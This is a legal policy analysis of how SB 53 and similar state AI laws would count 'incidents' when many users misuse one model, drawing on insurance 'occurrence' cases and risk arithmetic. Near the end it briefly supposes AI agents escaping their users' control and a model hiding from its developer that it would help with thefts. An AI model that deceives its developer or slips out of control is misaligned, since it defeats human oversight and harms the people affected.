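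It would be difficult to argue that the model's release alone makes separate misuses one incident. Even if SB 53 included the SEC's phrase or the EU's root-cause rule, 200 strangers who each found a different way to misuse a model would probably have caused separate incidents. Only "same origin" offers a realistic way to combine them, and only if the court looks past each attacker's own decision. Treating the release as the cause of a single incident therefore means reading more into the undefined word "incident" than most of these laws provide for in express language.

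The comparisons better support combining attacks that exploit a shared weakness. If 130 of the 200 users copied one published jailbreak, their attacks alone would have caused $1.04 billion of damage, which is above SB 53's threshold. California could argue that cybersecurity regulators already treat attacks like these as connected, and that a court can do the same because the act must be interpreted liberally.

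But the court would have to supply most of the rule. It would need to decide whether a shared seller links attacks as strongly as a shared weakness does, and whether attacks two years apart could count as one incident. The European Commission chose six months for its cybersecurity rules, and commenters suggested one or two years to the SEC. Nothing in SB 53 indicates which of these periods, if any, a California court should adopt.

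## How have courts counted when one decision came before many independent wrongdoers?

When courts have to count events, it is usually in insurance disputes, because many policies set their terms "per occurrence". The policyholder pays for each occurrence up to a fixed amount (called a deductible, excess or retention), and the insurer pays the rest, often up to a limit. Suppose an insurer covered the developer in the 200-user case for everything above $10 million per occurrence. If the misuses were one occurrence, the insurer would owe $1.59 billion. If they were 200 occurrences of $8 million each, it would owe nothing.

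A deductible works much like SB 53's threshold, because small losses matter only if the court adds them together. A limit has the opposite effect. If the insurer pays at most $10 million per occurrence, the policyholder wants the court to count as many occurrences as possible.

In the most relevant cases, one organisation's decision or failure came first and other people's acts then led to the harm. In most of these cases, though, those people were not strangers to each other, and some cases involved only one such person.

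### Thieves at a poorly guarded port

An English case comes closest to the 200 strangers. In 1985, the Port of Sunderland agreed to take delivery of two enormous, partly dismantled excavators used in opencast mining, and left most of the parts in the open at about four places around the port. Between March 1987 and September 1988, thieves took most of the electric motors, which contained copper, and other parts disappeared or were damaged. A port employee noted the vandalism.

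The machines' owner sued the port and won. The port's insurer paid about £3.16 million and then claimed on its own insurance, known as reinsurance. The reinsurers had agreed to cover only losses above £500,000 in each of the first two years and above £1.5 million in the third.

In *Municipal Mutual Insurance Ltd v Sea Insurance Company Ltd & Ors* (1998), the England and Wales Court of Appeal accepted that the thieves and vandals who targeted a port's machinery had probably acted independently, and that nobody could prove that any one theft had cost more than £500,000. The reinsurers argued that they therefore owed nothing. The court rejected this argument because the contracts applied the excess to all occurrences in a series "consequent on or attributable to one source or original cause". It found that the port's failure to protect the machinery was that cause.

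If SB 53 contained those words, California would have a good argument for adding the 200 losses together. But the court thought that if the clause had said only "any one event", the reinsurers would have had "a powerful argument" that each theft was separate. It quoted Lord Mustill, a judge in what was then the UK's highest court, who had said that an event happens at a particular time and place and in a particular way, while a cause can be a continuing state of affairs. *Reinsurance*, a note by the law firm CMS, also says that the word "event" makes it harder to combine losses.

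"Incident" is much closer in meaning to "event" than to "original cause". *Municipal Mutual* therefore supports counting each attacker's misuse separately more than it supports treating the release as the single cause of all the misuse, even though the court added the thefts together.

The case is also an imperfect match for a model's release. The original cause was the port's carelessness over 18 months, and the court did not suggest that agreeing to store the machines would have been enough to count as that cause. The equivalent for a developer would be leaving weak safeguards unfixed, not releasing the model.

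The court found one cause but still didn't combine all the losses, because each reinsurance contract covered one year. The court estimated that two thirds of the loss, about £2.1 million, fell in the second year. After the £500,000 excess, the reinsurers for that year owed about £1.6 million, and those for the other two years owed nothing. SB 53 has no yearly periods that would divide the losses this way.

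### A city's policy and its police

Richmond, California, faced twelve lawsuits accusing its police of violating people's civil rights. For each occurrence, the city paid the first $100,000, its insurer Mead Reinsurance covered the next $900,000, and a second insurer, Granite State, covered up to $5 million above that.

Suppose each lawsuit had cost $250,000, for a total of $3 million. If all twelve were one occurrence, the city would have paid $100,000, Mead $900,000 and Granite $2 million. If they were twelve occurrences, the city would have paid $1.2 million, Mead $1.8 million and Granite nothing. Each party argued for the count that would cost it less, the city and Mead for one occurrence and Granite for more.

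In *Mead Reinsurance v. Granite State Insurance Company* (1988), the Ninth Circuit counted twelve lawsuits against a city as two occurrences. Eleven alleged excessive force, which the court traced to an alleged city policy of condoning it. The twelfth alleged harassment without excessive force, which the court attributed to a different policy. Differences between the victims, their injuries and the dates did not change the count.

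The court had two reasons for focusing on the city's policy instead of the individual officers. The insurance contract treated "repeated exposure to substantially the same general conditions" as one occurrence. And under federal civil rights law, a city is liable only if the violation results from its own policy or custom, so the court reasoned that the city's liability came from the policy and not from each act of violence.

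A policy of condoning violence is more closely connected with the violence than a model's release is with a customer's theft. The comparison is therefore weak even if, as a supporter of the release-as-cause reading could argue, SB 53 is also about an organisation's conduct. A developer that knew criminals were using a particular jailbreak and chose to leave it open for months would be a better comparison. Even then, a state would need to explain how SB 53 could serve the same function as the "general conditions" clause did for Richmond.

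The court's grouping of the lawsuits also fits poorly with the release-as-cause reading. In the earlier example, a model's agents injure 30 people by attacking hospitals, while unrelated groups use the model's help with chemical weapons to injure another 30. Under the release-as-cause reading, the total is 60. A court that followed *Mead* and traced the two kinds of harm to different failures by the developer would instead count two totals of 30, both below the threshold.

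The Ninth Circuit treated the city's policy as a single *occurrence* but used the word *incident* for each act of misconduct. It explained that proving an unwritten city policy may require evidence of "more than a single incident" of unconstitutional activity. The court was not defining "incident", so this is only slight evidence of how lawyers use the word.

### Was Agent Orange one delivery or 20,000 sprayings?

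The case most favourable to the release-as-cause reading is about Agent Orange, a name for several herbicides that the US military sprayed in Vietnam. Uniroyal made 110 deliveries to military depots in North America between October 1966 and March 1968, and the military shipped the herbicides to Vietnam. It sprayed them, along with other companies' products, on perhaps more than 20,000 flights during the war.

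Veterans and their families sued the manufacturers, and Uniroyal spent about $12 million on its share of a settlement and its legal costs. It claimed this from Home Insurance, whose policies had deductibles of at least $100,000 per occurrence. Home argued that each spraying was a separate occurrence, which would have made the average loss about $500, so Home would have paid nothing. Uniroyal argued that the only occurrence was its alleged negligence in making the herbicide and failing to warn of its dangers.

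In *Uniroyal, Inc. v. Home Ins. Co.* (1988), a federal trial court in New York (the E.D.N.Y.) decided that the occurrence was the delivery of the herbicides to the military. It treated the 110 deliveries as one continuous occurrence because they were so regular and similar. The number of deliveries depended only on the size of the available railway wagons. According to a case summary published by the State of New Jersey (1992), a New Jersey trial court also traced another manufacturer's Agent Orange claims to a single, continuous occurrence in the United States.

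Delivery mattered because it was Uniroyal's last act of control over the herbicides. Afterwards, the military decided how to mix them, where to spray them and what precautions to take. Releasing an open-weight model is similar, because the developer cannot take back the copies or control how people use them.

But the court contrasted this with an ordinary commercial sale, in which the seller can often monitor how customers use the product, train their staff and recall the product. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is more like that seller, because it can watch for misuse and close accounts. Its last point of control may therefore be the particular conversation in which the model helps an attacker, so the court's reasoning here points towards the act-of-assistance reading.

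If a California court followed *Uniroyal* closely, 200 misuses of an open-weight model might count as one incident, while the same misuses of a model available only over the internet might count as 200. Nothing in SB 53 explains that difference, since its definition of deployment covers both kinds of release.

The decision does answer one objection to the release-as-cause reading, which is that a company selling access to 200 customers deploys its model 200 times. The *Uniroyal* court would probably have treated these sales as one continuous act, since supplying access to a model is at least as routine as filling railway wagons. Earlier courts had separately counted each of eight sales of contaminated bird seed and each of about 35 servings of contaminated sandwiches, but the *Uniroyal* court distinguished those cases, partly because the sales were fewer and less regular.

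Not every court would so readily treat multiple deliveries as one occurrence. ELR's *Michigan Chem. Corp. v. American Home Assurance Co* (1984) summarizes a federal appeal about a toxic flame retardant shipped as animal feed, in which the number of occurrences depended on the number of accidental causes of injury. According to *Uniroyal*, the appeal court treated each mistaken shipment as a separate occurrence.

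Three features of *Uniroyal* limit its use for SB 53:

- The policy's definition of an occurrence included "a continuous or repeated exposure to conditions", which SB 53's definition does not.
- The herbicide had one lawful buyer, which used it as intended, while the 200 users are criminals who make their own decisions.
- The court interpreted unclear wording in favour of the policyholder, as New York insurance law required, although it said it would have reached the same result without that rule.

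Home also pointed out that Uniroyal had treated each car crash caused by its defective tyres as a separate occurrence. The court replied that car crashes happen at separate times and have identifiable victims, whereas nobody could match each veteran's injury to a particular spraying. On this point, most AI-enabled attacks resemble the car crashes. A company usually knows when someone stole from it, and the 200 losses of $8 million can be told apart. The court's reasoning would better fit a developer's fault that caused many small harms nobody could trace.

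### When each shot counts separately

Florida's highest court took a much narrower view in a case about a restaurant shooting. In April 1997, George Koikos rented his restaurant to a fraternity for a graduation party. Two men who had been turned away came back, a fight broke out, and one of them opened fire, wounding five people. Two of the victims sued Koikos for failing to provide adequate security. His insurance covered up to $500,000 per occurrence and $1 million in total, so counting two occurrences instead of one would double the money available for their claims.

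In *Koikos v. Travelers Insurance Co* (2003), the insurer argued that there was one occurrence, the failure to provide security at Koikos's restaurant. The majority of the Supreme Court of Florida held that each shooting of a separate victim was its own occurrence. The victims could sue Koikos because of his negligence, but the court held that the occurrence was "the immediate injury-producing act", which was the shooting, unless the policy clearly provided otherwise.

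This reasoning closely resembles the argument that SB 53 separates the developer's contribution from the incident. In both texts, the law applies to an organisation because of its conduct, but a different word describes the event that causes the harm. If the restaurant's failure was not the occurrence, a developer can argue that its release is not the incident.

The insurer also relied on a clause about "continuous or repeated exposure" to the same harmful conditions. The court rejected this argument because the victims were exposed to bullets, not to a lack of security guards. It cited *H.E. Butt v. National Union* (1998), a Fifth Circuit case in which a grocery company's employee sexually assaulted two children on different days. According to that opinion, each child was likewise exposed to the employee, not to the company's negligent employment practices. The dissenting judge in *Koikos*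 objected that only one member of the Fifth Circuit's panel held this view.

*Koikos* also quotes another federal appeals court, which said in a case about abuse by a priest that a priest "is not a 'condition' but a sentient being". That distinction would help a developer when people choose to commit crimes with its model. It would help less if a fault made hundreds of AI agents escape their users' control, because the fault would be more like the asbestos and lead paint that the "exposure" clause was written for.

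However, the *Koikos* count is narrower than the per-attacker reading and would be hard to use under SB 53. In that case, a single gunman hit both victims in the same burst of shots. If an attacker used a model to injure 60 people one after another, *Koikos* would suggest 60 incidents of one injury each. The threshold for deaths and injuries would then apply only to acts that hurt many people at once, such as releasing a gas.

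The majority refused to treat the shots as one occurrence on the basis that they were close together in time and place, because a court would then have to choose an arbitrary interval. The dissent thought it absurd to count shots or victims, and gave the example of someone who kept squeezing the trigger of an automatic weapon and hit 100 people. It also cited a Massachusetts case in which a student killed two people and injured four over 18 minutes. That court treated the college's allegedly inadequate policy as the source of a single occurrence.

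### Almost the same wording, with the opposite result

In 2018, a former student killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sheriff Gets Appeals Win on Insurance for Parkland Shooting Suits* (2025). Victims filed 60 lawsuits against the local sheriff for failing to secure the school after the shooting started. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in its opinion on the sheriff's insurance policy that coverage applied only after his office paid $500,000 per occurrence.

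The insurer wanted to count every gunshot that caused an injury, according to the law firm Butler's *Decoding the Number of Occurrences*. Even if only the 17 deaths had counted, the sheriff's office would have had to pay up to $8.5 million before the insurance covered anything. The court counted the whole shooting as one occurrence, so the office had to pay $500,000 only once.

*Koikos* seemed to require the opposite answer. Carlton Fields' *Cause and Effect*, a law firm's analysis of an earlier ruling in the sheriff's case, describes the two policies' definitions of "occurrence" as nearly identical. The trial judge explained the different results by saying that the definition was ambiguous and that courts must resolve ambiguity in the policyholder's favour, which meant two occurrences for the restaurant's owner and one for the sheriff. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the result for the same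 reason.

The table shows which side wanted the losses combined in each case. It uses "claimant" for the person or company claiming on the insurance.

| Case | What came first | What followed | Who wanted one count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Municipal Mutual* | A port's poor security | Many thefts, probably by strangers | The claimant | One cause, with losses divided by year |
| *Mead* | Alleged city policies | Police misconduct in twelve lawsuits | The claimant and its first insurer | Two |
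| *Uniroyal* | Delivery of herbicides | Perhaps more than 20,000 sprayings by one military | The claimant | One |
| *Koikos* | Alleged lack of security | One gunman's shots | The insurer | One for each victim shot |
| Parkland (Eleventh Circuit) | Alleged failure to secure a school | One gunman's shots | The claimant | One |

The claimant got the count it wanted in every case except *Mead*, where it wanted one occurrence and got two. This doesn't mean the judges simply sided with claimants, because the court in *Municipal Mutual* based its decision on the wording and did not rely on any ambiguity. But in *Koikos* and the Parkland case, "occurrence" could mean either one shot or a whole massacre, and the courts used the rule about ambiguity to choose.

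That rule exists because insurers generally write the policies and could have made them clearer. SB 53 is a statute, not an insurance policy, so a court would have no policyholder to favour. The nearest equivalent would be the act's instruction to interpret it liberally, which favours the law's purposes rather than the developer. The count alone doesn't make *Koikos*, which produced many occurrences, a precedent for developers, or the Parkland appeal, which produced one, a precedent for the state.

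### Did any court require a common plan?

None of these decisions used the per-attacker reading's test of a common plan. In *Municipal Mutual*, the thieves probably had no common plan, but the court still added their thefts together because the contract grouped losses by original cause. In *Mead*, the city's alleged policy connected the officers' acts, whether or not the officers had ever discussed it.

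In *Koikos*, by contrast, one person committed the whole attack, yet the court counted each shooting separately. A single attacker was therefore not enough to make the shootings one occurrence under that policy, although attacks by many people could be one occurrence under the Sunderland contracts.

Supporters of the per-attacker reading can therefore cite *Koikos* to argue that the developer's earlier decision is not the incident, but the case doesn't help them explain why a gang's 200 thefts should count as one incident. A case such as Parkland, in which a court treated a whole attack as one event, would better support that point.

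*Koikos* gives an example of wording that would have made the shots one occurrence. An insurance policy for the World Trade Center combined all losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes", whatever the time or area involved. A federal court held that the two planes hitting the towers within sixteen minutes of each other on 11 September 2001 were one occurrence under this clause. The hijackers had a common plan, but the clause grouped losses by similar causes, regardless of who had planned them.

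That clause might also have combined some of the 200 misuses. If most users had copied the same jailbreak, a court could reasonably have found a series of similar causes. SB 53 has no similar clause.

### Does the count settle who is responsible?

The number of incidents does not determine whether a supplier is responsible for its customers' crimes. The *Koikos* majority similarly explained that it was deciding how much insurance was available, and that another court would still have to decide whether the restaurant's owner had been negligent.

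The Agent Orange litigation shows even more clearly that a court can count occurrences when nobody has proved at trial what caused the injuries. Some veterans left the class action and sued separately. A court dismissed their claims because they could not prove that the herbicides caused their injuries, and because the manufacturers had a defence as military contractors. The court in *Uniroyal* still had to count occurrences, because the company had reasonably settled with the other veterans and needed to know how many deductibles applied. The court treated the deliveries as one occurrence.

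The *Koikos* dissent describes an Arkansas case in which a sporting goods shop sold weapons to a man who shot a police officer, killed and wounded several others, and then killed himself. The state's highest court found a single occurrence under the shop's insurance policy. That ruling decided how to count the harm under the policy, but not whether the shop should have to pay the victims, which would normally depend on what it knew and how careful it had been.

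The Arkansas case also involved only one buyer. If the shop had sold guns to 200 unrelated people who each killed someone, and each sale were an occurrence, there would be 200 occurrences, unless the court merged routine sales as in *Uniroyal*. Treating one customer's shootings as a single occurrence therefore doesn't show that different customers' shootings should be combined. The equivalent for an AI model would be to combine everything one user did with it, which is closer to the per-attacker reading than to the release-as-cause reading.

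### How much of this applies to a safety law?

California courts have also tended to count occurrences for insurance by cause rather than by injury. The law firm Troutman describes a dispute between the insurers Safeco and Fireman's Fund over a landslide that caused damage over four policy periods. The court found one occurrence because "one uninterrupted cause or event" led to all the damage.

A developer would argue that a criminal's decision breaks the causal link between a model's release and the harm. The Sunderland theft case shows that a court can trace harm to a cause before such decisions, but the contract there required the court to look for an original cause. No crime caused the landslide in the California case, so that case leaves open what would break the link.

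The size of the threshold might help California. In *Uniroyal*, the court took the deductibles of more than $100,000 as a sign that the parties expected an occurrence to be a large event with many claims. The state could argue that the legislature also expected an incident to be large, since it set the threshold at more than $1 billion, and that counting each $8 million theft separately would make the threshold almost useless.

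This argument goes too far, because SB 53 would still cover large attacks if each attacker were counted separately. Examples include a pathogen that kills 60 people or an agent that destroys $2 billion of equipment. In Uniroyal's case, counting each spraying separately would have left the company with no insurance for the kind of harm its herbicides were most likely to cause. A high threshold shows that the legislature was concerned about large incidents, but it does not make many small incidents count as one large one.

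The *Uniroyal* court also said that an occurrence should be an event over which the insured company has some control, because the insurer must set its premium before anything goes wrong. This argument is less helpful to the state than it first appears, even though a developer must also assess catastrophic risk in advance and controls the release but not the attackers. An insurer needs the company to have some control because it is agreeing to pay for the company's future liabilities. SB 53 asks the developer to foresee what might happen after deployment, including what other people might do, so the incident does not have to be something the developer controls.

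One of the few relevant rulings that did not depend on an insurance policy also concerned the Parkland shooting. A victim's family sued the local school board, and according to Claims Journal (2025), the Florida Supreme Court held in 2020 that the shooting was a single incident under sovereign immunity, the rules that restrict lawsuits against public bodies. This ruling is closer to SB 53 than any of the insurance decisions because it used the word "incident" and the court did not have to favour a policyholder.

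The Florida decision is persuasive evidence that one attacker's many acts can be a single incident, and so a reason not to count each shot separately, as *Koikos* did. It might also help persuade a California court that "incident" can still cover a coordinated operation after the legislature removed "scheme" from SB 53. But a law that restricts claims against a school board has a different purpose from one that requires AI developers to report danger. The Florida court also had only one gunman to consider, so it did not have to decide whether shootings by unconnected people at several schools would be one incident if the same security failure had made them all possible.

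## What does each count change for risk assessment and legal duties?

Courts in the insurance cases counted events after the harm had happened. The AI laws also require developers to assess harm in advance, so the count affects both what a developer forecasts before release and what it reports afterwards.

Suppose n unrelated people each misuse a model once and cause losses L₁, L₂ and so on up to Lₙ. If T is the threshold, the misuse meets it in these cases:

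- On the per-attacker reading, the largest single loss must exceed T, so max(L₁, …, Lₙ) > T.
- On the release-as-cause reading, the sum must exceed T, so L₁ + … + Lₙ > T.
- On the act-of-assistance reading, we add up the losses that came from each act of help by the model, and at least one of those totals must exceed T.

In the 200-user case, each loss is $8 million and the threshold, T, is $1 billion. The largest loss is 0.8 per cent of the threshold, while the sum of the losses is 160 per cent of it. With 400 users, the sum would double to $3.2 billion and the largest loss would still be $8 million.

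The sum of the losses can't be smaller than the largest loss, so any misuse that meets the threshold T on the per-attacker reading also meets it on the release-as-cause reading. The two readings differ only when the sum exceeds T but no single loss does. Deaths and serious injuries need a separate calculation, with T equal to 50 people.

### Why the number of users matters on either reading

Even if a developer counts each attacker separately, the number of people who use its model still matters, because more users make it more likely that at least one will carry out a very large attack.

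Suppose 400 people each have an independent 0.1 per cent chance of using a model to kill more than 50 people. The chance that none of them does so is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67 per cent, so the chance of at least one such attack is about 33 per cent. With 40 people it would be about 4 per cent, and with 4,000 about 98 per cent.

Each of these attacks would meet the threshold alone, so nobody would need to add them together. The definition of catastrophic risk concerns the risk from the developer's deployment of the model, which gives all 400 people access, so the developer couldn't defend itself by showing that no single user was likely to attack. None of the acts specifies how likely a harm must be for the risk to be "material", but a one-in-three chance of a mass killing would surely be enough.

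The calculation assumes that the 400 people act independently, which is often unrealistic because one published jailbreak can help all of them. Suppose instead that a jailbreak has a 5 per cent chance of spreading. If it spreads, each person has a 2 per cent chance of carrying out an attack, and otherwise nobody can. The expected number of attacks is 0.05 × 400 × 0.02 = 0.4, the same as before. But the chance of at least one attack is now only about 5 per cent, and if the jailbreak spreads, we should expect eight attacks.

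When each attack is small, a shared jailbreak can make the harm more likely to reach the threshold. Suppose each attack seriously injures three people, so it takes 17 attacks to injure more than 50. If each of the 400 people has an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking, we expect four attacks, and the chance of 17 or more is roughly one in a million. Now suppose instead that a jailbreak has a 5 per cent chance of spreading, and that each person has a 20 per cent chance of attacking if it spreads and none otherwise. The expected number of attacks is still four, but if the jailbreak spreads, we expect about 80 attacks and 240 injuries. The chance of more than 50 injuries is therefore about 5 per cent.

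| Situation with 400 people | Expected attacks | Chance of threshold harm, per-attacker reading | Chance of threshold harm, release-as-cause reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large attacks, independent | 0.4 | 33% | 33% |
| Large attacks, shared jailbreak | 0.4 | 5% | 5% |
| Small attacks, independent | 4 | None | About one in a million |
| Small attacks, shared jailbreak | 4 | None | 5% |

A developer that uses the release-as-cause reading therefore needs to estimate both how many of its users are dangerous and how likely its users are to share a method. The links between attackers on the ladder described earlier affect this estimate, even if a court would ignore them when counting incidents.

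### Risk models and the number of attackers

Some published risk models include the number of attackers explicitly. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Many of the researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risk. They estimated four factors for each kind of attack:

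- the number of attackers;
- how many attempts each attacker makes in a year;
- the chance that an attempt succeeds;
- the damage from each success.

Combining these factors gives the expected damage per year. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

The 200-user case fits this approach easily. If 400 attackers each make five attempts a year, 10 per cent of attempts succeed and each success causes $8 million of damage, there will be about 200 successful attacks and $1.6 billion of damage. A single attempt by one attacker, with a 10 per cent chance of causing $16 billion of damage, has the same expected damage. On the per-attacker reading, only the lone attacker poses a catastrophic risk.

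Expected damage is therefore a poor guide for a developer that counts attackers separately, because the developer needs to know the chance that a single attack will cause more than $1 billion of damage. Expected damage is closer to what the release-as-cause reading requires, but it is an average, and the statutory definition concerns the risk of exceeding a fixed amount. Expected damage also covers one year, while the definition sets no period.

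Murray and colleagues separate three ways AI can help attackers: making each attack more likely to succeed, letting attackers launch more attacks, and letting them target larger and better-defended victims. More attacks would quickly increase the total on the release-as-cause reading. On the per-attacker reading, a thousand extra attacks on small shops would make no difference, but access to larger victims could be decisive.

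In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems at the time increased the estimated risk. The number of attackers and the number of attempts both contributed, but no single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. If each attack causes far less than $1 billion in harm, a developer that uses the per-attacker reading could leave this extra harm out of its assessment of catastrophic risk.

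The estimates are very uncertain, though. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. This may be partly because only probabilities are capped at 100 per cent. When a language model was used to simulate experts, its estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70 per cent. If a human estimate of total damage were $1.6 billion, an estimate 70 per cent lower would be $480 million, and the choice between them would decide whether the damage reached the threshold on the release-as-cause reading.

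Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet. They also assume that attackers have full access to a system's dangerous capabilities, either by bypassing its safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. In the earlier example, this means the jailbreak has already spread. A developer with good safeguards would need to estimate separately how likely they are to fail and how many attackers a failure would help.

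### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

Developers usually start with a model's capabilities, not the number of attackers. According to Murray and colleagues, industry safety frameworks typically rely on "if-then scenarios", in which the developer applies certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a given level of dangerous capability. The researchers object that a capability test doesn't measure risk and so can't show how much the safeguards reduce it. For instance, a test of whether a model can write working malware gives the same result whether 40 people or 4,000 will have access to the model.

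The laws allow this approach because they let a large developer define its own capability thresholds, including in several tiers. On the per-attacker reading, a developer could set a threshold at the point where the model would help one person or group cause more than $1 billion in damage.

On the release-as-cause reading, a much less capable model could pose a catastrophic risk. For example, an agent that can steal $8 million at a time could pose one if 126 people are likely to misuse it. The developer couldn't use a capability test alone to determine whether that was likely, so its thresholds would also have to account for who could use the model. The developer might need stricter safeguards for a model with a hundred million users than for an equally capable model with fifty carefully chosen customers.

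The developer writes the framework, so it can choose a counting rule and publish it there. The rule would have legal consequences, because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty. Suppose the developer commits in its framework to review its safeguards whenever one jailbreak causes $100 million of known losses. It would have to do the review even if a court would count the attacks separately. It could remove the commitment, but if that was a material change, it would have to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

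Under the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed, independent auditors will also check whether large developers comply with the framework requirements, and must describe and explain any material deviation. If a framework doesn't explain how to count a repeated harm, an auditor can't easily tell whether the developer has ignored one.

### Which duties depend on the count?

The count directly affects the duties that use the term "catastrophic risk", and it has little or no effect on the others.

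| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | Does the count matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish a framework | In force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | Yes |
| Developers publish a report with each release | In force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Only for large developers' risk summaries |
| Developers report harm from a catastrophic risk | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of a determination or a reasonable basis for belief | Within 72 hours of a reasonable basis for belief | Yes |
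| Developers avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | In force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Developers respect whistleblower protection | In force | Not in the act | From 1 January 2027 | Sometimes |

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts when it releases a new or substantially modified model, including the release date, intended uses and any general restrictions. This duty is the same however incidents are counted. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. If a large developer expects many $8 million thefts but counts each one separately, it could leave them out of the assessment, and readers of the summary might never learn about them.

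Large developers also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The release-as-cause reading helps little here because the model may not have been released. If a company ran 200 internal agents that each caused $8 million of damage, someone who wanted to add the losses together would have to argue that the company's decision to use the model caused them all.

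### Could a different count make a statement false?

Suppose a developer announces that theft by AI agents poses no catastrophic risk, although it expects unrelated users to steal $1.6 billion in total. The statement is false on the release-as-cause reading and true on the per-attacker reading, though even then it might be misleading if the public took it to mean that losses would be small.

All three acts protect a developer's statements if they are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that relied on the per-attacker reading would have a good chance of meeting this test, since the wording supports that reading fairly strongly. It would be safer still if it also stated that it had assessed each attacker's harm separately.

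In the copy of the California act in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false statements. An honest mistake about the number of incidents could therefore excuse a false statement but not a failure to report an incident. The mistake might still reduce the penalty for not reporting, because the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

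California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois caps. For a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue.

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the California and New York acts impose these civil penalties only on large ones. An earlier version of the Illinois bill published by the Illinois General Assembly has the same limit. So a start-up with a sufficiently powerful model and $100 million in revenue would have to report threshold harm but would not face these penalties if it failed to.

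### Would whistleblowers have to count correctly?

California protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about violations of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Illinois has similar rules, but New York's act has no whistleblower protection, according to Morrison Foerster.

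Suppose an employee learns that a chatbot has helped sixty unrelated people make chemical weapons, and expects each of them to kill one person. This could be a catastrophic risk on the release-as-cause reading but is not one on the per-attacker reading, under which the employee might worry about losing protection.

However, the employee may not need to be right. California requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses the danger, and the unsettled meaning of "single incident" should make it easier to show that a belief was reasonable. It is less clear whether this test protects mistakes about the law's meaning as well as mistakes about the facts. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, which employees can use if they believe in good faith that there is such a danger or a violation. The act also leaves California's general whistleblower law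 in place, including for employees in other jobs.

In the 200-user case, the employee would have another difficulty, because stolen money is a loss of property but may not be a danger to public health or safety. Even if the thefts counted as one incident, the employee might have to rely instead on a violation of the act, such as a failure to report the losses.

### When does a developer discover a slowly growing incident?

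On the release-as-cause reading, the total may pass the threshold on a day when nothing unusual happens. In the 200-user case, the 126th theft passes the threshold but looks just like the 125th. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, but the act doesn't define "discovering".

Suppose there is one theft a day from 1 March 2027, and the developer learns of every second one on the day it happens. The 126th theft, on 4 July, brings total losses to $1.008 billion, but the developer knows of only 63 thefts and $504 million in losses. Suppose it also has good evidence that it learns of half of all thefts, so it can estimate that total losses are above $1 billion.

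Under the New York State Senate's amending bill, the developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to support "a reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. If the estimate is good enough to support that belief, the developer would have to report in both states by 7 July.

In California, the developer might argue that it hasn't discovered the incident until it knows about specific losses above $1 billion. It would never reach that point, because even after all 200 thefts it would know about only 100, worth $800 million. The state could reply that a company can discover an incident by inferring it from the evidence, in which case the report would be due by 19 July. The state's view seems better, because otherwise a developer could avoid reporting by not asking victims how much they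 had lost.

But none of the acts expressly requires a developer to search for every loss. A large developer's framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, which gives a developer using the release-as-cause reading some reason to keep a running total of losses. This would be especially difficult for an open-weight model, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see suspicious conversations but may not know how much money the user later stole.

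The New York and Illinois tests also seem to depend on the facts a developer knows, not on its opinion about the law. If a court decided that the 200 thefts were one incident, a developer that knew about them but had counted them separately could have missed the deadline months earlier.

The per-attacker reading doesn't fully remove the problem. If one person's agent steals $5 million a day from a bank's customers, the total will exceed $1 billion on the 201st day. The developer may also learn about a sudden attack immediately but take months to discover that the attacker used its model. Still, one attacker usually leads to one investigation, and police or the victims are more likely to add up the losses.

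There is also some doubt about whether the harm has to reach the threshold. The definition of a critical safety incident refers to "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose a chemical weapon attack could easily have killed 500 people but killed ten. Normally we would say that a risk has materialised only if the feared outcome has happened, which would require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A broader interpretation would cover any harm from the dangerous situation, including the ten deaths.

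Under that broader interpretation, the release-as-cause reading could require a report very early. If a developer had foreseen $1.6 billion of theft by its users, even the first $8 million theft would be harm from that risk. Nobody would need to decide when the total passed $1 billion, but the threshold would then be almost irrelevant to reporting, which is a good reason to doubt the broader interpretation.

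### Reports that need no threshold

Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes even one death or bodily injury, regardless of the threshold or the meaning of "single incident".

If one of the 200 users' agents escaped its user's control and injured a security guard, the developer would therefore have to report the injury, whether or not it was part of the same incident as the thefts.

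Deception by a model can trigger reporting without causing actual harm, but only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This trigger depends partly on the count, because the count affects what qualifies as a catastrophic risk. If a model hid from its developer that it was willing to help many people commit small thefts, the developer might have to report this on the release-as-cause reading but not on the per-attacker reading.

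The 24-hour rule for imminent risks of death or serious physical injury doesn't create an independent trigger either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. A developer that learned a user planned to poison one person would not have to give a warning under this rule, although it should still call the police.

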